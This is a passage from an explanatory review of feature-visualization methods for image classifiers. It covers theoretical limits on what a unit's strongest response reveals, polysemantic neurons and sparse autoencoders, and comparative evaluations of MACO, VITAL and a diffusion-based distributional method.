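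The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Through most of InceptionV1, the 2017 method's image for an output unit doesn't produce the same overall activations as photographs of that unit's category. So a paw in the cat unit's image isn't enough to show that the network uses paws to recognize cats in photographs. The network may still use paws, though, and the image may still show some of the features that matter.

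Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may explain why people in the forced-choice experiments did better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images. This is plausible but untested, because those experiments used units from the middle of the network, while the check for a mismatch used output units. A direct test would measure the mismatch for the units that people had judged and check whether people did worst on the units with the largest mismatch.

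Passing the check would not make a method trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass while its visualization shows a realistic cow in a field. The image would activate the same units as the photographs and pass the check, but a viewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the unit detects cows. The same paper also contains theorems on the general limits of what a unit's maximum can reveal about the unit.

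Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend running the check on every new visualization method and always looking at dataset examples too. On their conference poster, they advise using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. For instance, the cow unit's image would suggest that the unit detects cows, but testing it on photographs of cows on a beach and of empty fields would refute that hypothesis.

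## What does a unit's strongest response leave out?

A feature visualization shows one input that activates a unit very strongly. The viewer has to infer from that example how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues asked under what conditions this inference is certain to succeed. Their theorems apply more broadly than their experiments, covering any method that presents a unit's strongest response as an explanation.

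### Predicting a function from its extremes

The theorems treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives an activation for every possible image. An image is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 (for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528), and activations also lie between 0 and 1. The viewer receives four pieces of information:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

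Ideally, feature visualization provides the image with a unit's lowest activation, the image with its highest activation ($x_{\max}$), and those two activation values. Real visualizations provide less, because the search may stop at a lower local maximum instead of reaching $x_{\max}$.

The viewer then uses some rule $D$ to predict the activation for all other images. The rule can be a computer program or a person's intuition. In the theorems, the rule's error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation on any image, written $\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty$.

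One very simple rule limits this error. Proposition 1 is that a viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For example, if a unit's activations range from 0.2 to 0.8, the viewer guesses 0.5 for every image, without using the two images, and is off by at most 0.3.

According to Theorem 1, no rule that does use them can promise a smaller error. For every rule $D$ and every unit $f$, there is a unit $f'$ with the same visualization, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

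$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two functions of one variable. One stays at the minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and then climbs to the maximum. The other reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point, the two functions differ by the whole range. Their visualizations are identical, so the viewer has to make the same prediction for both, and that prediction is off by at least half the range for at least one of them.

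Theorem 2 concerns the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Here too, for every rule and every non-constant unit, there is a unit with the same visualization for which the rule gives the wrong answer on some image.

Two constructed examples show how simple such pairs can be. The first uses $x^{10}$ and $1 - (1-x)^{10}$ for inputs between 0 and 1. Both functions increase over the whole range, from a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ to a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$.

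| $x$ | $x^{10}$ | $1 - (1-x)^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two units with the same preferred image would have the same feature visualization, even if one responds only to near-perfect examples of that image and the other responds to almost everything.

In the second example, an image has just two pixels, with brightness $x$ and $y$. One unit computes $0.9x + 0.1y$ and the other $0.1x + 0.9y$. Both units have their minimum, 0, when both pixels are black, at $(0, 0)$, and their maximum, 1, when both are white. When only the first pixel is white, they give 0.9 and 0.1. The visualization doesn't show which pixel matters more, even though these units are as simple as the filters in a network's first layer. In their proof for such functions, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit with its minimum at $(0,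 0)$ as fully recoverable. This pair is a counterexample, so the problem affects more functions than their proof allows for.

A different limit on the search would solve the problem in this case. If the search must keep $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, as in Erhan and colleagues' fixed-norm method, the best image is about $(0.99, 0.11)$ for the first unit and $(0.11, 0.99)$ for the second, which reveals the weights. Geirhos and colleagues also note that a regularizer could make such functions predictable. But the fixed norm works here because each unit is a weighted sum of pixels, and units in deeper layers are not.

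### How much knowledge would be enough?

Theorems 1 and 2 and several related results cover ten classes of function, ranging from black boxes, about which the viewer knows nothing, to constant functions.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation? | Can they tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
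| It is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or evenly sloping pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No | No |
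| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Predict" in the second column includes approximate prediction to any accuracy the viewer chooses. A "no" means that almost every unit in the class shares its visualization with another unit for which the same rule is badly wrong, though prediction may still work for some units. Knowing that a function is convex helps somewhat, because it reduces the guaranteed error from half of the range to a quarter.

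The limit on the slope is the most interesting condition for real networks, because training can influence it. Suppose the activation rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. If the slope never exceeds 1.2, the activation at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because any other value would require a steeper slope on one side. With a limit of 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary image classifiers probably have steep slopes, because the tiny pixel changes in adversarial examples drastically change their output. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, but not enough to prevent tampering in the network that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

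Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a link between simplicity and interpretability in a real network. They measured how sharply the gradient turned from one search step to the next, because the gradient of a simple unit, such as a weighted sum of pixels, would point in the same direction everywhere. For each of 84 InceptionV1 units, they started the search from the 20 photographs that activated the unit most. Units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, $p = 0.001$). A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last image, had no relation to people's scores (0.02, $p = 0.86$). They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right, especially since the first correlation weakened as they included more steps and was significant for only some of the path lengths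 they examined.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These worst-case results show that a misleading counterpart exists for nearly every unit, but a network trained on photographs might contain few or none. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. They concede that nobody knows how often this happens. Finding out would require a detailed theory of what networks learn from realistic data, which doesn't exist yet.

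The table's result for trained networks is weaker than it sounds. It covers any network that has the smallest possible average error on some dataset, and the proof uses data chosen to fit the required function. The proof doesn't show whether training on ImageNet photographs would ever produce such a function.

A single badly predicted image also counts as a failure. The theorems don't require that image to be a photograph, so a viewer could be right about every photograph and still fail on an image of static.

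The theorems are therefore compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people predict activations better than chance, because a person's guesses may happen to suit a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the person can't tell from the picture alone whether they are looking at that unit or at a counterpart for which the same guesses are wrong. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. Borowski and colleagues sampled most of their units at random, so their result is evidence that misleading counterparts don't dominate in InceptionV1, at least for the most extreme photographs. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary photographs, since accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs with two other networks.

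The theorems do rule out a guarantee based on the extremes alone. Neither a better search nor a more skilful viewer can provide one, because the theorems already assume a perfect search and apply to every possible rule the viewer could use. Natural exemplars have the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently close by.

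Measuring a unit's response below its maximum can provide information that better pictures of the maximum cannot. In the first constructed example, one measurement at $x = 0.5$ distinguishes the two functions. For a real unit, the equivalent is to record its responses to photographs that span its whole range of activations, including those that activate it only moderately.

### Units with several triggers

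The functions in the first constructed example each have one peak and differ in how quickly the activation falls away from it. A unit in a real network can have several peaks for unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* calls a neuron monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly, and polysemantic if several features can. Its example, from *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues, is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

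A single synthetic image tends to hide a unit's responses to other kinds of input. If a unit's strongest response to cars is slightly weaker than its strongest response to cats, even a perfect search ends at a cat. The image correctly shows what activates the unit most, but it can't explain why the unit responds to a photograph of a car.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might detect a property they share that people overlook, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a way to check this. If the neuron detected sleekness, generating many different images for it should also produce other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. In experiments on neurons of this kind, only cats and cars appeared. This makes sleekness unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shared property that nobody has thought to look for.

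Polysemantic neurons are not rare. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects the evidence, starting with a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Other researchers examined neurons in a small language model and found that they responded to an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns each. In another cited study, the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in its predecessor GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations. That figure probably overstates how common polysemantic neurons are, since a short explanation would also fail for a neuron with one complicated role.

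### Making more than one image

A unit can also respond to many forms of the same thing, but a single image shows only one of them. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two types of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes at a certain angle only when the light and dark bands are in a certain position, while a complex cell responds to them wherever the bands are. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the activation stays above 80 per cent of its maximum for every position of the bands, but it is slightly higher for one of them. Activation maximization therefore produces a single striped patch for either cell, which hides the most important difference between them.

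Repeating the search from new random images doesn't reliably help. When Cadena and colleagues ran six searches on the complex-cell model, four ended at the same highest point.

The 2017 article, whose subtitle is *How neural networks build up their understanding of images*, used its term that rewards differences between images to get more variety. Cadena and colleagues developed a related method that searches for $n$ images at once and maximizes

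$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term rewards high activation. The second is a prior, in which $P(x_i)$ is the image's probability under a separate model of natural images. The third rewards the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, where $d$ compares the activations the images produce in the preceding layer.

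For an ideal complex cell, rewarding the smallest distance between images spreads them evenly over all positions. Rewarding the average distance would produce only two different images. Half the batch would be copies of one image, and the other half would be copies of it with light and dark reversed, because this split makes the average distance as large as possible.

A larger $\lambda$ gives more variety but lower activation. For each unit in VGG-19, the researchers used the largest value that kept the average activation at or above 90 per cent of the maximum. In one layer with 256 units, this made the most similar images at least twice as different as without the third term, and up to 100 times as different for some units. A network with the same design but random weights was much less tolerant of such differences, so VGG-19 must have learned this tolerance.

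The images showed that units differ in which variations of a pattern they respond to. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the background's colour or the position of the grid lines. Another responded only when a circular shape appeared in the lower half of its field of view, but the shape's size and colour could vary. ResNet-50 had far fewer units of the first type in comparable layers, a difference that ordinary activation maximization would not have shown.

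These experiments also revealed a problem with visualizing a whole channel. Maximizing a channel's average activation fills the image with whatever pattern activates the channel across all positions at once. One detector responds to a circular pattern in a particular corner, with rays leading away from it, but its channel visualization looked like a field of slanted edges, with no circular pattern. Most of the research on reliability uses this average, so some of its images may have lost information in the same way.

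The method still finds only images that activate the unit at close to its maximum. It would miss a second trigger that reaches 60 per cent of that maximum, however many images the researcher requests.

### One image for each group of photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses photographs to produce varied images for a unit. The paper suggests that a single image for the "bell pepper" unit may turn out badly because red, green and yellow peppers all activate the unit. Different parts of the image develop towards different peppers, producing unnatural mixtures of colours and fragments.

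For an output unit of CaffeNet, the method takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the category and records the 4,096 activations that each produces in a late layer. It compresses each set of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, which places similar photographs close together on a flat map. A standard clustering algorithm divides the map into ten groups. For each group, the method averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre and starts activation maximization from this blurry average instead of from noise.

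The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. The images for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For some of the grocery-store images, the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first, ahead of "grocery store". This is consistent with the training photographs, many of which show little except fruit.

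For a unit inside the network, the method uses the 1,000 photographs, or parts of photographs, out of 50,000 that activate the unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed slightly in rotation and colour, and in later layers they could show quite different scenes, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches.

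Because the method starts from averaged photographs, it can find triggers that a search from noise would miss, but only if the photo collection contains them. A unit with two triggers still gets ten images if the researcher chooses ten groups. For an output unit, the groups reflect the variety of photographs within a category, even if some kinds don't activate the unit strongly. Traces of the averaged photograph may also remain in the result, which makes it harder to tell what the network contributed.

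### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

If units commonly respond to several unrelated things, showing a set of images for each unit is awkward, because the reader has to sort the images into themes and the same theme may appear in many units. Researchers therefore began looking for something other than single neurons to visualize.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and needs to represent six features that rarely occur together. Each feature can activate a different pair of neurons: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD. When only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. But each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated features.

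In this constructed example, visualizing neuron A would show one of its three features or a mixture of them. Maximizing the combination A + B − C − D would instead produce an image of a single feature, the one that activates A and B. The combination equals 2 for that feature, −2 for the one that activates C and D, and 0 for the other four, because each of those activates one neuron that is added and one that is subtracted.

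*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. If a network has two neurons for two features, and one neuron outputs 2 × cat + car while the other outputs cat + 2 × car, both neurons are polysemantic even though the network has enough neurons for its features. Whether or not the polysemanticity comes from superposition, the features are easier to find in combinations of neurons than in single neurons. The essay mentions a study of language models in which many neurons were polysemantic but combinations of a few neurons recovered concepts cleanly.

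In a real network, nobody knows the right combinations in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a common version, which first converts a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of features $z$ and then tries to reconstruct the activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

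Training sets the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to minimize the difference between $a$ and the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder must reconstruct each input from only a few active features. This encourages a separate feature for each recurring pattern, because a feature that mixed unrelated patterns would make the reconstruction less accurate.

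Activation maximization works almost the same way on a sparse autoencoder's features. The program maximizes an entry of $z$, usually before the TopK step, instead of a neuron's activation. The points about priors and noise still apply, and so do the theorems, because a feature, like a neuron, is a function that assigns a number to every image. A sparse autoencoder can reduce the number of unrelated triggers, but a feature's strongest response still doesn't determine its weaker ones.

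### How researchers visualize these features

*SALVE* applied activation maximization to features from the last layers of a ResNet-18 that classifies objects into ten categories. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image began as noise, then showed vague circles, and finally showed objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. *SALVE* also used heatmaps to show which parts of photographs activated each feature, and changed the network's weights to test what the features did. Weakening the main feature for churches reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other categories.

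Another feature responded to towers, and its natural exemplars included churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which the network could presumably still recognize from other features such as stained glass. A feature that responds to two categories need not be polysemantic, since the categories may share a visible shape, as they do here. However, this network was a much easier case than one trained on all of ImageNet, because it had only ten categories, which matched its main features almost one to one.

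In the larger study of vision transformers, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. They considered activation maximization but did not use it, because they judged its images less effective than photographs and harder to interpret for this type of network.

Whole photographs made it hard to tell what early-layer features responded to, because these features are often active in only a patch or two. When the researchers instead showed the patches that activated each feature most strongly, even early features that had seemed meaningless had a consistent theme. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only those that fitted within a single patch. Others responded to lines, colours or curves. A feature in a later layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals, which are easier to recognize when more of the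 picture is shown.

This finding complicates the comparison between synthetic images and natural exemplars, because how well photographs explain a unit depends partly on how researchers present them. A whole photograph is a poor way to explain a detector that uses a small part of it.

The researchers and 16 students without specialist knowledge were shown 640 randomly chosen features and neurons per layer, without labels, and rated each as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable. In every layer, both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where features could represent concepts such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

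The ratings measure how well people think they understand a feature. Colin and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to whether people can predict where the feature will be active. The labelling scheme also had categories for features that respond to several distinct groups of images and for features with no recognizable theme, so a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee that every feature has a single meaning.

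## Have newer methods made the images more trustworthy?

Sparse autoencoders change what researchers visualize. Other recent work changes how they make the image, usually to make it clearer or more realistic. A clear, realistic image can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a unit responds only to the colour red, and a new method produces a lifelike apple for it. The image is natural and easy to recognize, but it wrongly suggests that the unit detects apples. Papers on new methods often treat realism, recognizability and faithfulness to the network as one achievement, although each needs a different test.

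### Networks trained to resist small changes

Engstrom and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent produces recognizable images on adversarially trained networks. They describe adversarial training as a prior on what the network learns rather than on the image. People hardly notice tiny changes to a photograph, so a network trained to ignore them is more likely to rely on the features people use.

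A made-up example shows how adversarial training could remove noise. Suppose two patterns distinguish cats from dogs. The coarse one has a strength of +5 in photographs of cats and −5 in photographs of dogs, and the fine one has strengths of +0.5 and −0.5. A network trained in the standard way can use both, and may give the fine pattern a large weight to make up for its weakness. If adversarial training can change either pattern by 1, it can turn a cat's fine pattern from +0.5 to −0.5, but it can only reduce the coarse pattern from +5 to +4. The fine pattern no longer helps tell cats from dogs, so the network learns to ignore it and the gradient no longer adds it to the image.

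In a related test, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until its activations in a network's second-to-last layer resembled those of a different photograph. For a standard network, a small change was enough, and the result still looked like the original. For an adversarially trained network, the change had to be much larger than any used in its training, and the result looked like the second photograph. So images that the adversarially trained network represents similarly also tend to look similar to people, which makes a picture of what activates one of its units more informative.

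Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye alone that the synthetic images matched the photographs that most activated a unit, and they showed two random units as examples. In the later matching experiment, photographs still helped people more than synthetic images did.

### MACO fixes the frequencies

Fel and colleagues wanted clear images without retraining the network or using a learned image generator. Their method, MACO (short for magnitude constrained optimization), starts from the description of an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The 2017 method adjusts both. MACO sets every magnitude to the average for ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

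$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

Here $r$ holds the magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. Fel and colleagues adjusted the phases because studies of human vision found that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so they stay weak in the image, and the search can't fill it with high-frequency noise. MACO needs only two kinds of random transformation. One adds slight noise, and the other crops the image to about a quarter of its area on average.

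The fixed magnitudes also hide something about the unit. Take the simplest case, a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels. Apart from a constant factor, its activation is

$$f = \sum_k w_k \, r_k \cos(\varphi_k - \psi_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the unit's sensitivity to wave $k$ and $\psi_k$ is the phase it responds to most. The best choice is $\varphi_k = \psi_k$ for every wave, whatever the sensitivities are. A unit that responds mainly to fine stripes and one that responds mainly to broad shading would get the same image if their preferred phases were the same. Deeper units are more complicated, and the random crops loosen the limit, because it applies only to the whole image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs, for example to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant.

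MACO was compared with the 2017 method on 500 output units from each of three networks, ResNet50V2 and two vision transformers. MACO's images were closer to photographs of the right category, both in the networks' intermediate layers and by a standard measure of realism. Other classifiers also recognized them more often. For ResNet50V2, six other networks recognized between 82 and 97 per cent of MACO's images, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the 2017 method.

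Further tests on one of the transformers show where the improvement came from. In this table, a lower distance means the image is closer to photographs of its category in the intermediate layers.

| Method | Random transformations | Distance from photographs | Output unit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | none | 735.9 | 12.4 |
| 2017 method | its usual set | 673.3 | 3.2 |
| MACO | none | 707.3 | 11.7 |
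| MACO | noise and crops | 617.9 | 5.1 |

Fixing the magnitudes alone brought the images only slightly closer to photographs, while combining it with noise and crops brought them much closer. The images closest to photographs activated the unit less than half as strongly as those made without transformations. Fel and colleagues conclude that plausible images don't necessarily maximize the unit's activation, so a researcher has to choose between plausibility and maximum activation.

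### Adapting the search to vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a token, and has no channels in the usual sense. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* treats one position in that list as a channel and combines its values across all tokens. The search can then maximize the result as it would a channel's activation in a convolutional network.

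The paper compares a transformer, ViT-B/16, with three convolutional networks, using the Fourier method and 1,000 steps per image. All four networks produced recognizable features for the "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" outputs, but the transformer's images looked more abstract and had less distinct boundaries. The paper attributes this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, whereas convolutional filters work on small areas. That may be right, but the comparison relies on visual inspection, and the same search settings may suit transformers less well. Fel and colleagues had reported that the similar 2017 method fails on ViT, but the two papers share no test of success, so it's hard to say how much they disagree.

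### VITAL matches the activations of photographs

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, changes an image until it produces a similar distribution of activations to a set of reference photographs in several layers, rather than maximizing a unit's activation. For an output unit, the references are 50 random photographs of the unit's category. For an inner unit, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most.

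To compare distributions, the program sorts the values in each channel and compares those with the same rank. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its sorted values are 0, 0, 1 and 5 for the references but 0, 2, 3 and 3 for the image. The error is the average squared difference, $(0^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2)/4 = 3$. The program reduces this error by strengthening the highest response and weakening the two in the middle. If the channel detects eyes, several vague eyes become one clear eye. Matching the distributions therefore discourages the repetition common in feature visualizations. Sorting also discards positions, so the match within a channel doesn't keep the parts of an object in the right places. Görgün and colleagues found that VITAL, like other methods, has difficulty with complicated arrangements, such as the parts of an ambulance.

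Matching everything in the references would also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass behind a bird whose beak activates the unit. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response, so that activations that contributed little have little influence on the picture. VITAL computes these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's activation among the inputs that produced it and repeats this backwards through the layers.

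Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance scores on an output unit for a type of mushroom. The picture showed a whole mushroom without the scores but concentrated on the cap when they were added, apparently because the network hardly uses the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between making a picture easy to understand and making it faithful to the network's reasoning. Their main results for output units don't use relevance scores.

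They then tested whether the images were recognizable to ResNet50, the network they had made them for, and to CLIP, a separate network that matches images to written descriptions. For comparison, they included DeepInversion, a method that maximizes the score for a category while also matching some statistics of the network's activations.

| Images for ResNet50's output units | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
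|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly | – | 69% |

The results for DeepInversion show that a network can recognize an image generated from it even when another network can't. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's images slightly more often than photographs (68 against 65 per cent), so recognition doesn't measure how closely an image resembles the network's usual inputs.

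MACO did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where other classifiers recognized most of its images. The results don't contradict each other, because the network, image size and other settings differed. They do show how much a method's score depends on the set-up. For 90 inner units, Görgün and colleagues also compared the activations from synthetic images with those from each unit's 50 strongest photographs. The synthetic image produced the higher activation in about 31 per cent of comparisons for the 2017 method, 26 per cent for MACO and 56 per cent for VITAL. A search that maximizes activation should easily find images that activate a unit more than photographs do, as it did in InceptionV1, so the searches for the two older methods, used here as baselines, probably stopped well short of the maximum.

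VITAL's images also depend partly on the choice of reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other categories to the 50 correct ones, CLIP's recognition rate for the resulting images fell from 67 to 47 per cent, while ResNet50 still recognized almost all of them. Nanfack and colleagues altered a network so that images of goldfish activated unrelated units, and VITAL would probably draw goldfish for those units.

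#### The two user studies

Fifty-eight people took part in the first study, which had three parts:

- In the first, they saw the names of ten categories and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture matched the name. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.
- In the second, they rated pictures for ten inner units against real image patches that activated the unit strongly. VITAL had a similar advantage over MACO.
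- In the third, they described nine pictures in their own words, without a category name. A language program then measured how similar each description was to the correct name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion.

The third part gives the best evidence that VITAL's pictures are recognizable, because participants had no name to guide them. The second part gives much weaker evidence, because VITAL builds its pictures from patches that strongly activate the unit. A high rating for resemblance to such patches mainly confirms that the method worked as designed.

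The second study was the occlusion experiment in which VITAL had a small lead on inner units. For output units, the 42 participants were right 100 per cent of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 93 per cent with MACO and 90 per cent with the 2017 method. With scores this high, the task could hardly distinguish the methods. For inner units, participants were also more confident with VITAL (2.43 out of 3) than with MACO (2.14). Neither study tested natural exemplars alone as the explanation, so neither shows whether people would learn more from VITAL's images than from the photographs used to make them.

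### Deriving the constraint from a principle

MACO and VITAL both make their images share properties with photographs, chosen because they seemed reasonable and worked well. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a constraint from a general principle. The method looks for a distribution of images that activate a feature strongly on average but otherwise differ as little as possible from natural images.

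Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images, $q$ the distribution to choose, and $s(x)$ the feature's activation for image $x$. The difference between the distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare in $p$. The problem is to find

$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

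where $m$ is the required average activation. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

so each image's ordinary probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. A higher $m$ requires a larger $\beta$.

This constructed example has only three kinds of image. The third column includes only images with an activation of at least 1, as a search through a dataset with a fixed threshold would. The last column follows the principle, with $e^\beta = 11$, which gives the same average activation as the third column.

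| Activation | Natural images | Threshold of 1 | KL-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| *Average activation* | *0.11* | *1.10* | *1.10* |
| *KL divergence from natural images* | *0* | *2.30* | *1.51* |

Most images produced with the threshold only just pass it. The KL-minimal distribution contains more strong examples and is closer to natural images overall. However, 29 per cent of its images don't activate the feature at all, which could confuse a viewer who expects every picture to show what the feature detects. A higher $m$ would make such images rarer.

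Zhou and colleagues use the same framework to criticize activation maximization. A search with a penalty finds the single most probable point of some distribution, and that point may be very atypical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although nearly all real sequences contain about 60. Similarly, an optimized image can combine all the properties that raise the activation more fully than any photograph does.

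The method draws images from the new distribution with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, calculates how to increase the feature's activation, and shifts the image slightly in that direction. The diffusion model takes the place of $p$, so the method is open to the objection that a learned generator's contribution is hard to separate from the network's.

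In one of the paper's experiments, Zhou and colleagues guided the images with both a feature's activation and a written description. As they gave the description more weight, the images came to show quite different things, while the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against adding outside goals. But it also shows that quite different images can activate a feature about equally, so the diffusion model's biases could determine much of what appears in the picture.

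The main tests used features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the vision network DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with MACO and DiffExplainer, which finds a text prompt for an image generator. They adjusted all three methods to reach similar activations. For 100 random features, their method scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality, though its lead over DiffExplainer on one of them was negligible (6.78 against 6.75).

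Four people and two language models then saw four images per feature from each method, without knowing which method produced them. They described the common theme and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The people's average rating was 2.92 for the new method, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The descriptions for the new method also agreed slightly more. This is reasonable evidence that the new method's images have clearer themes, although four people is a very small sample. But the raters didn't have to predict the feature's response to anything, so they could agree on a theme and still be wrong about what the feature detects.

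### Do the images reflect how networks process photographs?

The table shows what each paper measured, and whether it compared its images with natural exemplars or examined how the network processes them internally.

| Source | Looking natural | Being recognized | Comparison with natural exemplars | Internal processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | by eye | by eye | two units, by eye | not tested for the visualizations |
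| Fel and colleagues (MACO) | realism score | six classifiers; occlusion task | none with people | distance from photographs in intermediate layers |
| *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* | by eye | by eye | none | none |
| Görgün and colleagues (VITAL) | realism score | CLIP; two user studies | activation strength, not usefulness to people | similarity to photographs in the second-to-last layer |
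| Zhou and colleagues | two quality scores | four people, two language models | none in the blinded ratings | none in the main experiments |

MACO's distance score comes closest to the sanity check by Geirhos and colleagues, which compares synthetic images with photographs layer by layer. MACO's images were clearly closer to photographs than the 2017 method's were. For one transformer, the distances were 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the 2017 method. But Fel and colleagues don't report the distance between two photographs of the same category or of different categories, so we can't tell whether 1,097 is close to normal processing.

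VITAL would probably do well on a similar check, because it matches activations to those of photographs. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that the picture explains the unit, as in the example of cows that always stand on grass. Relevance scores might separate the cow from the grass, but only if they correctly identify what the unit uses.

### Testing synthetic images on the human brain

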